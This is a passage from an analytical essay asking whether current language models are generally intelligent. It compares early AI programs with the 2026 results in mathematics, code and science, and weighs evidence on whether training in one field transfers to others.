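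McDermott conceded that most AI researchers were responsible people who did good work, and that other fields probably had faults just as bad. His test is also fair, because a program that really understands something should still be convincing when its main loop is called G0034.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks described the related mistake of taking performance for competence, which people make even when nobody has chosen a flattering name. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (Brooks, 2015) discusses a 2014 program that could correctly label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also point to the baby, and would never mistake a jumbled collage of baby parts for a baby. The program could be fooled by the collage, and could not have guided a robot's hand to the baby to pick it up. Brooks said much the same of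 chess programs, which beat everyone but can't explain to a pupil why one kind of move is better than another.

It is sensible to guess at a person's wider competence from one performance because human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations, but a machine's abilities may be combined quite differently. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still applied this warning to AI ten years later.

Brooks's warning has held up better than his examples. Brooks (2017) wrote that no program could understand one page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and language models passed that point years ago. Machines can gain related abilities they once lacked, sometimes quickly, so it is better to test for those abilities than to assume that a machine has them or never will.

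### The questions

Lighthill and McCarthy also disagreed about an automatic landing system for aeroplanes, which Lighthill held up as a triumph of ordinary engineering. Before certifying it, the regulator had demanded convincing evidence that it would fail less than once in ten million landings. McCarthy answered that the system had radio signals to guide it and a straight runway guaranteed to be clear, and that it could not have landed on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes. A general machine would need to be reliable, as Lighthill asked, and to perform in conditions nobody had prepared for it, as McCarthy asked.

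Together with the older criticisms, this gives six questions to ask about an impressive system.

1. Does one unchanged system do many unrelated tasks? A toy success usually comes from a program that does one thing, or that its builders have to rewrite for each new thing.
2. Who supplied the knowledge of each domain? In a toy success, people work out what matters in the domain and write it into the program, and they have to start again for the next domain.
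3. Over a full inventory of human abilities, are there large holes? Somebody has to draw up the inventory before looking at what the system does well, or the list will flatter it. A toy system has holes nearly everywhere, including right beside its best skill.
4. Does performance hold when the task is enlarged, reworded or new? If adding a few more blocks or changing a few words ruins the result, the success was a toy one.
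5. Does it hold when repeated? One good run proves little, especially if the builders chose which run to show.
6. Does it hold in work that nobody simplified? The warning sign is a person who quietly removes the awkward parts of the job before the machine starts.

In his complaint about Dreyfus, Papert objected to the question "can computers play chess, yes or no?" because some computers could play it to some degree. The answers to these six questions are also matters of degree, and they should include a comparison with people. Most people couldn't solve a twenty-disc Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and even careful professionals sometimes perform badly.

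The question about knowledge is the easiest to misread. Medical students get nearly all their knowledge from other people, and their abilities are still real. The early programs were limited because someone had to prepare knowledge specially for them, one domain at a time. A system that can learn a subject from material people produced for their own purposes is much less limited, even though its knowledge still comes from humans.

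### Five programs, six questions

Three of the programs worth comparing need a little more explanation.

DENDRAL, a program begun at Stanford in 1965, helped chemists identify molecules from mass spectrometer data. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses, and the chemist has to work out what the original molecule was. The chemical formula alone leaves many possibilities. Twenty carbon atoms and forty-two hydrogen atoms, for instance, can join in 366,319 ways. DENDRAL used chemists' rules about how molecules break apart to narrow the field, then listed candidate structures with the most plausible first. Chemists could use it on real samples, so it was not a toy in that respect, but each family of molecules needed its own rules. A later companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, inferred some such rules from examples.

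Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws. IBM's engineers had tuned its evaluation function with help from grandmasters and were allowed to adjust the program between games.

AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in 2016. Its neural networks trained on about 30 million positions from games between people, and then it improved by playing against itself. The program used the networks to pick out promising moves and estimate who was winning, which guided its search. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with only the rules and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

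| | GPS | SHRDLU | DENDRAL | Deep Blue | AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many unrelated tasks? | Eleven kinds, all small and formal | No, only blocks | No, only molecules | No, only chess | No, only Go |
| Who supplied the knowledge? | Ernst and Newell, task by task | Winograd | Chemists, by hand | Engineers and grandmasters | Mostly learned, from human games and self-play |
| Large holes? | Yes: couldn't read a puzzle in English | Yes: couldn't say whether a pyramid can support a pyramid | Yes: no use outside its part of chemistry | Yes: couldn't explain a move | Yes: couldn't play chess |
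| Enlarged, reworded or new? | Larger problems defeated it | New sentences, if close to the demonstration | New samples, from families with rules | New positions, but not new rules | New positions, but not new rules |
| Repeated? | Yes, on the same encoded problem | Hardly tested by outsiders | Yes, on the same data | Lost one game of six | Lost one game of five |
| Work nobody simplified? | No | No | Yes, within limits | Full tournament chess, itself a toy domain | Full professional Go, itself a toy domain |

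A system can do very well on one of these questions and still be narrow. DENDRAL did useful work in real laboratories, but nobody expected it to do anything except chemistry.

The biggest change across the table is in the knowledge row. In 1965 Dreyfus argued that chess players "zero in" on a promising part of the board before they start counting out moves, and that programs could only count. He thought progress on such abilities would have to wait for a completely different kind of computer. Wollowski (2024) notes in *Alchemy and AI* that AlphaGo Zero uses pattern recognition to evaluate positions, and it runs on digital computers. It also creates its own heuristics, so the program Sutherland had described as missing now existed for at least one game.

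But Go is still a toy domain, and a program that plays it brilliantly can have strange weaknesses. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, won fourteen of fifteen games against KataGo, a very strong program of the same general type. He slowly surrounded a large group of its stones, a plan that a decent human player would have spotted.

GPS is the hard case. It was the only one of the five that its makers presented as general, and it has the best answer in the table on the number of unrelated tasks. A description preserved by Atari Archives praises it for redirecting a single mechanism to a variety of tasks "with a minimum of effort". People now say very similar things about language models.

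But the effort was minimal only if one ignores how much of the thinking people had done before GPS started, even in logic, where it did best. Newell, Shaw and Simon gave GPS a way of planning that ignored unimportant details. To do this, they sorted its twelve rules by hand into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to an expression, and four "inessential" ones. Dreyfus objected that seeing what is essential in a problem is the part that takes insight, and that the programmers had done it themselves.

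By 1969, GPS could handle eleven kinds of task, which was impressive, but a person had prepared each one. Someone would have had to do the same work for a twelfth, and most of what people do for a living is much harder to encode than a river crossing. A forecaster who asked who had prepared the tasks would have been more cautious than one who only counted them.

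## What one model now does in language, code, mathematics and science

AI companies now announce records in mathematics, programming and cryptography, but different systems often hold them, so the records can make one unchanged system look more versatile than it is. The field as a whole was already broad when Simon spoke in 1957, so it matters which system produced each result. Some results come from models that anyone can pay to use, some from stronger models that companies keep to themselves, and some from programs that engineers built for one kind of problem. It also matters how much people guided the system and how good its harness was. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

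### Lighthill's disappointments

In 1972 Lighthill counted translation, speech recognition, handwriting recognition, theorem proving and chess among the field's disappointments. Current language models can attempt all of them, though not equally well.

| | Around 1970 | Current language models | Specialised programs today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Worse than human work, at about twice the price | Good on ordinary text in widely used languages | Faster and cheaper in bulk, seldom more accurate |
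| Speech | Small vocabularies, spoken carefully | Some models take in recordings directly, others need a separate transcriber | Faster and cheaper for plain dictation |
| Handwriting | "Completely out of reach", in Lighthill's view | Can read a photographed letter, with mistakes on difficult hands | Faster at sorting post |
| Theorem proving | Swamped by irrelevant facts | Can prove new theorems | Better on enormous formulas in propositional logic |
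| Chess | An English county club player | Far below the best programs | Better by a wide margin |

For decades the best translation programs could only translate, but by 2024 general models had caught up. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2024) placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from Anthropic, in the top group for most of the eleven language pairs in the field's annual contest. Nobody had to write rules to teach the model everyday facts about the world. Languages with little written text remain harder because a model has less to learn from.

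Chess, which AI's founders thought would lead to everything else, is the one item on the list where general models still look poor. Stockfish, a free program that runs on a phone, would beat any of them. A language model with access to a computer can run Stockfish, but then the win is due as much to the harness as to the model.

### From proving theorems to the Riemann hypothesis

The biggest change is in mathematics, and most of it happened within a year. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). AlphaEvolve uses a language model to write and rewrite small programs, and keeps the ones that score best on a test. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of the problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on eight. Gómez-Serrano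 thought an expert in the right area might have found any one of the results in a few months.

Unreleased general models then went much further. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes this as only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward.

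On 6 October OpenAI released many more results. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, counted 377. Most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Ernst and Newell had to prepare each of GPS's eleven kinds of task by hand, whereas OpenAI's staff could usually just state the problem. Unlike the organisers of the Georgetown translation demonstration, OpenAI also published statistics on how many problems its model had attempted.

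The most famous result of the year concerns the prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below a million. A simple way to estimate that number is to add up 1/ln t for every whole number t from 2 to a million, where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error always stays small. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld worked out exactly how small: for any x above 2,657, the hypothesis keeps the error in the count of primes up to x below

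√x × ln x / 8π

That allows an error of about 550 in the count of primes up to a million. Up to a trillion, where there are more than 37 billion primes, it allows an error of about 1.1 million.

The error depends on the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero. Each zero that matters adds to the error a wave that grows like x raised to the power of the zero's "real part", its horizontal position on a graph. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all these zeros have real part 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). If he was right, every wave grows only like √x. For more than 150 years, nobody could rule out zeros with real part very close to 1, whose waves would grow almost as fast as x itself.

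In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it raised the share of zeros known to lie on the critical line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. An AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says that the real parts of all the zeros stay some fixed distance below 1, followed in October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

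On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account of the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a toy setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding place in the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". At one point the argument needed a chain of mathematical objects called theta lifts, and Claude proposed a chain length that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

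So a person guided the move from the toy setting to the real problem, where the early programs failed. Another company's model may also have contributed, because Alpöge's timeline of the discovery starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) couldn't tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill in using AI and how much from better models and more computing power, but thought both surely contributed.

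The proof is certainly correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly, and that several proof checkers accepted the proof.

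But there is no paper that a mathematician can sit down and read. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version runs to about 60,000 pages. A person who had proved the hypothesis could normally give a lecture on it, so Brooks's warning about inferring competence from performance still applies. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously.

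This result is especially good evidence because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that one could previously ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to suit it.

### Physics, algorithms and codes

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. *Yang-Mills Exists*, on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), traces this type of theory to a 1954 paper by Yang and Mills. Physicists have relied on the theory for decades without knowing whether it made complete mathematical sense in four dimensions. The proof shows that it does, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, as Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) noted in *I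 spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, who kept it from the public while they checked it. They wrote that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, and that the hard part is deciding whether the theorem is the one announced. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) found OpenAI's formal theorem "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on.

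Other proofs concern the speed of algorithms. The Fourier transform turns a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies that make it up. The standard method, about sixty years old, needs roughly n log n steps for n measurements. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a method among OpenAI's October results that needs very slightly fewer. On 24 November OpenAI proved that, for the standard kind of circuit, about n√(log n) steps are enough and no method can do much better. *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (Maier, 2026) describes this result and notes that the proof, too, has been checked in Lean. For a million measurements, the factor multiplying n falls from about 20 to about 4.5, though constants that the formulas leave out could cancel the saving in practice.

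Anthropic and OpenAI also proved, within hours of each other, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, called the determinant and the permanent. If the table's rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for calculating the determinant of a large table, but the new proofs show that there are none for the permanent, even though its formula only changes minus signs to plus signs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that many experts saw this as a step toward solving P versus NP, the most important open problem in computer science.

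On 30 November Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption relies on how hard it is to find particular points in it. The Record (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack for quantum computers and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

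The attack matters in theory but not yet in practice. According to Quanta Magazine, it would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe, and the encryption it breaks is not widely used. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026) found that the attack does not break the American standards, but expects it to improve.

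### Code

SHRDLU hardly worked outside its demonstration, but Claude can work on software that people use. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) described converting about 535,000 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. He was the only engineer supervising Claude, which converted nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read carefully. Anthropic owns Bun, so Sumner was not a typical customer.

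*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI bill was about $120,000.

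Rewriting an existing program suits AI unusually well, because the old program defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run the same tests on both and compare the results. Writing software for a customer who is unsure what they want is much harder. Still, these were enormous programs with real users, and nobody had cut them down to make the job manageable.

### Examinations and laboratories

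Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2, a model on general sale, scored 74.2% with tools.

Some of this rise is less impressive than it looks. The exam's makers threw out questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the early scores were bound to be low. The newer model also used tools, and most of the questions have been public long enough that some could have leaked into training data. Even so, a rise from 8% to 74% would be hard to explain without a large improvement in the models.

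Another weakness of the score as a measure of breadth is that about 41% of the questions are in mathematics. A model that got all of those right would need only about 56% of the rest to reach 74.2%, so it could do badly in several smaller subjects without this being visible in the total.

The exam's questions have known answers, but scientists spend much of their time on questions that don't. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu et al., 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing.

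These are the scientists' own estimates, and some of the survey's authors work for Google, which sells AI. The backlog is the more interesting finding, since a company has little reason to exaggerate it. It suggests that AI helps more with producing ideas than with finding out which are true. A language model can suggest an experiment in a minute, but running it may still require someone to grow cells for three weeks.

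### How much of this belongs to one system

Much of the most spectacular mathematics came from models the public could not use. OpenAI credits an internal frontier model with the October results, and an internal Claude model produced the cryptography papers. Alpöge, who used Claude, had months of experience using it for mathematics and a lifelong interest in the problem. The evidence from public models is less dramatic. Fable 5.2, which anyone can pay to use, does well on hard questions in many subjects and can also write code and translate a letter.

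The evidence does not show that one model proved the Riemann hypothesis, rewrote Bun and made advances in cryptography. To say so is to treat different versions of Claude, used by different people, as a single system. The mistake would have been worse in 1957, when the checkers program and the theorem prover had only the computer in common. Today's internal models are mostly stronger versions of the public ones, and OpenAI says it is working to release the model behind its October results.

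Even if one counts only models on general sale, the answer to the first question is yes. No earlier program, including GPS, came close to doing so many unrelated things without someone rebuilding it or describing each new problem in a special notation. (Engineers may still have trained the models for each field separately, which would make the range less surprising.)

### Is it general intelligence?

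In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues answer yes. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego. They define general intelligence as ability in many domains (breadth) and strong performance within them (depth). They don't require perfection, since no person knows everything.

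They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson sets out in an article for their university:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a March 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real humans.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
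- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever achieve.

They argued that leading models had reached the first two tiers and that nobody should demand the third, because hardly any human would reach it. Since then, models have arguably reached at least part of the third tier with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though Alpöge shares the credit.

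Their argument is an inference to the best explanation. When we judge other people's intelligence, they write, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads". We watch how people talk and solve problems, and conclude that they are intelligent because nothing else explains what they do as well. The four think fairness requires applying the same standard to machines.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a good inference must use all the evidence, including how the machine came to produce its answers. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they should be more careful if they know the shop is full of convincing fakes. He also imagined a giant table listing a suitable reply to everything anyone might type. It would pass any test of conversation, but the only intelligence involved would belong to the people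 who wrote it.

Maudlin is right that a machine's origins matter, since, as Brooks warned, its abilities may not come in the combinations we see in people. But the giant table is an unconvincing comparison for the results of 2026. The table looks unintelligent because someone has already put all the answers in it, whereas no one had already written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026) made a stronger version of the objection in *Nature*. Chen and colleagues compare the outputs of a mind and a language model, treating both as black boxes, but Vannacci wrote that "this symmetry is fictitious". Human intelligence is the natural phenomenon from which we got the concept, and we don't fully understand how it works. Engineers built language models, and we know that they work by predicting tokens (words or pieces of words). He argues that this mechanism is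 enough to explain what they do, so we don't need to add intelligence to the explanation. Vannacci would change his mind if a system's behaviour went beyond what its known mechanism could explain.

It is hard to see how any machine could pass that test, because a machine's mechanism accounts for everything it does, whether it is a pocket calculator or something far cleverer than we are. Vannacci says that artificial general intelligence is possible in principle, but his test would prevent anyone from recognising it. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also doesn't explain why it can find one proof and not another. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

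Two critics thought that the comment changed its subject partway through. Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, noted that it first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks people can do. When critics point out that some of those tasks involve moving about in the world, Chen and colleagues call that a bias toward humans, even though their own definition refers to humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly objects that they treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. The difference matters for forecasts of human-level AI because a model could be intelligent in a reasonable sense of the word and still be unable to do a large part of people's intellectual work.

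In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an expansion of their short reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, that companies increasingly train for them, and that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people from photographs without, and could do it with new pictures, but nobody concluded that pigeons could reason flexibly about people.

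Their best evidence is a comparison of how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, which hid a difference in confidence. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or hold back, while the models still gave confident answers.

Other parts of the reply have dated quickly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's mathematical results as solutions to a few isolated problems, some of which had stayed open mainly because they were obscure. That was a fair point about early 2026, but it doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. They also complained that models are sensitive to the wording of a prompt and inconsistent outside controlled tests. This complaint doesn't depend on how hard the problems are, since a model that can prove a famous theorem could still get an invoice wrong.

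## Whether the breadth is general or trained in field by field

Developers may have prepared language models for one field after another, much as Ernst and Newell prepared GPS for each task, but on a larger scale. The second of the six questions is who supplied the knowledge, and the answer depends on how engineers train these models.

### How a model gets its range

Training starts with next-word prediction, in which the model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability p, its penalty is −ln p, which is about 4.6 when p is 1% and about 0.7 when p is 50%. The training software then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words.

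The training text comes from all over the public web, and predicting it well takes many kinds of knowledge. A model predicts stories about fish markets slightly better if its weights somehow reflect the fact that cooks buy fish. Winograd had to write down all the facts about blocks that SHRDLU used, but a language model learns facts about fish from text that people wrote for other reasons.

A model with only this training continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Engineers therefore train it on requests paired with good answers. They also ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second network (a reward model) to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model until its answers score well. SHRDLU needed a hand-written grammar to recognise a command, whereas a language model learns from examples what a request looks like and can then respond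 to requests on subjects the examples didn't cover.

The next step is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem sixteen times, and a checker gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

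GPS needed a table of which operators might reduce which differences. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error which steps tend to work, but people still have to supply problems and a way to check the answers. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) used three kinds of checker. For mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the known one. For code, the checker ran the model's program on test cases. For science, where a correct answer can take many forms, a second language model judged whether the answer agreed with the reference.

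A model can also pick up a task from its prompt, without any change to its weights. If a user makes up a notation and gives two or three examples, the model can often continue correctly. This ability, which engineers didn't program, comes from predicting text full of lists and tables whose later entries follow the pattern of the earlier ones. SHRDLU could do a little of this when a user defined a "steeple", but only with words and objects that Winograd had already given it.

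For the first step, then, the model does much better than GPS on the second question. People supplied the knowledge, but they didn't prepare it for the machine one field at a time. The later steps are more worrying, because somebody has to decide which fields get demonstrations, problems and checkers.

### The field-by-field objection

In a 2025 letter, *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the machine-learning researcher and teacher Andrew Ng agreed that training on the public web had made language models far more general than earlier programs. But he wrote that developers had since used nearly all the open text, and he called further progress "piecemeal". To make a model do well in a niche of healthcare or finance, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of data about that niche and then clean it. To train it to use a web browser, they may have to build many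 simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks.

Suppose a developer buys demonstrations from lawyers, then from accountants, and then builds a practice copy of a hospital's booking software. Each step makes the model better at one more thing. All the skills end up in the same network, behind the same chat window, so people see a single general system, but it may be a large number of narrow successes stored together. Developers may be working through one task after another, as AI researchers always have, but faster and with the results kept in one place. In that case, a model's breadth measures how many fields its developer has paid for. The argument from breadth relies on breadth being a reason to expect success in the next field, and here it would not be.

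AI developers pay for training material in many fields. Mercor, a company in San Francisco, recruits professionals to write and grade material for AI laboratories. According to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models. Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to its experts. If they averaged $100 an hour (a guess), that would pay for about four million hours, or roughly 4,000 people working full time for six months. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

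Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts. Mercor also bought a firm that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications in which AI agents can practise. Foody writes that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with kinds of work on which nobody has yet evaluated the models.

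The trade is similar in China. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (roughly, "The Ferocious AI Data Companies", 2026) describes a shift from labelling pictures and text to supplying tasks, practice environments and checkers. A record of how someone used an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440, and a full record of a piece of work for around 10,000 yuan. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

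Foody sells this material, so he has an interest in saying that each profession needs its own. His customers have no such interest, and they still buy it. But some of the money pays for testing models rather than training them. The spending also can't show that skills fail to carry over from one field to another. A laboratory that wants a good legal model will buy legal data if that is the cheapest way to get one, even if training on mathematics would have helped a bit. People also need specialised training, and a lawyer's need for law school doesn't imply a lack of general intelligence.

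### Training on one field and testing on others

A more direct test is to train a model on one field and see what happens to its other abilities. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Leading developers don't publish what they train on, so most of the public evidence comes from much smaller models that anyone can download.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than twenty such models and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains had not carried over to other fields. They then trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on mathematics alone. The version trained to imitate worked solutions got better at mathematics, but its score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. The version trained with reinforcement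 learning improved from 29.7% to 40.6% in programming and from 42.6% to 57.7% on hard science questions, while its ability to follow instructions held steady.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) weakens what looked like good evidence that reinforcement learning teaches something general. It applied reinforcement learning to the same untrained model, using mathematics problems from the same collection. Programming still improved, from 29.4% to 35.3%, but following instructions fell from 66.2% to 59.6%. The model also got worse at spotting false answers, where Huan and colleagues had found an improvement.

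They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, and its other abilities often moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. Mathematics training cut Qwen's score for using software tools from 30.9% to 22.7% but raised Gemma's from 43.3% to 52.6%. One of Qwen's failures involved a request for five facts about axolotls. Before training, it called a fact-finding tool once, as the test required. After training, it made the same call, then wrote the rest of the exchange itself and called the tool again.

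The two experiments also show how easily researchers can overestimate transfer. On a test of planning, Huan and colleagues measured a gain of 55 points from mathematics training, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured only 12. The final scores were almost the same, 65.4% and 66.1%, but the untrained model scored 10.7% in the first experiment and 54.3% in the second. Untrained models often fail tests because they ramble or put the answer in the wrong place. Almost any further training can fix that, and the resulting gain looks like transfer even though it has little to do with planning.

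In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 5,000 problems from one field at a time to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The table shows how many percentage points the model gained in each field.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
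| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic raised the model's mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. The logic problems were all about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie, so these problems can't have taught the model any algebra. It must have learned its mathematics earlier, from the web, and almost any practice helped it use what it had learned.

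The science gains are harder to trust. Training on mathematics raised the model's score from about 10% to 20% on a test with four choices per question, but both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured the same model at 43.4% on a version of this test both before and after training on mathematics.

In the logic column, the model began at about 21%. Logic training raised its score to 98%, and no other training raised it above 33%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues had found the same pattern across six fields, with models of two sizes. Their models got better at mathematics, programming and science when trained on other fields, but hardly improved at logic, reading tables or predicting a program's output until they trained on those tasks directly. The researchers attribute this to the web having far more material on the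 first three fields than on the other three.

Transfer seems to work best where the model has already learned a lot, and training in one field can also lower scores in another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics training raised puzzle scores from 9% to as much as 24% but cut the programming score of one version of the model from 67.5% to 29.6%. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on science and then on mathematics lost 12.9 points in science.

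Skills that are new to the model are a harder test. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models practised building a structure that sorts items by one number. This gave them little help when they had to build a similar structure for points with two coordinates, which requires one extra operation. However, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) found that training on artificial logic problems improved scores on real benchmarks, and that problems in a richer logic improved them more.

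In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) tested whether a model would keep using a method it had learned when the problems changed. They showed a 7-billion-weight model the code of a function that scrambles a string of digits, along with an output, and asked for two inputs that would produce it. After training on eighteen functions, the model got about 90% right on six new ones, usually by working backwards through the code. But when the strings got longer, it worked backwards less than half the time and often tried to guess all the digits at once. On functions that changed the length of the string, its accuracy fell to 6%.

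Mixing in easier-looking problems with only one possible answer repaired much of the damage. These problems were less like the test than the original training problems, but they rewarded working backwards. So narrow training can produce a general method, though the model may need the right mixture of problems before it uses that method elsewhere.

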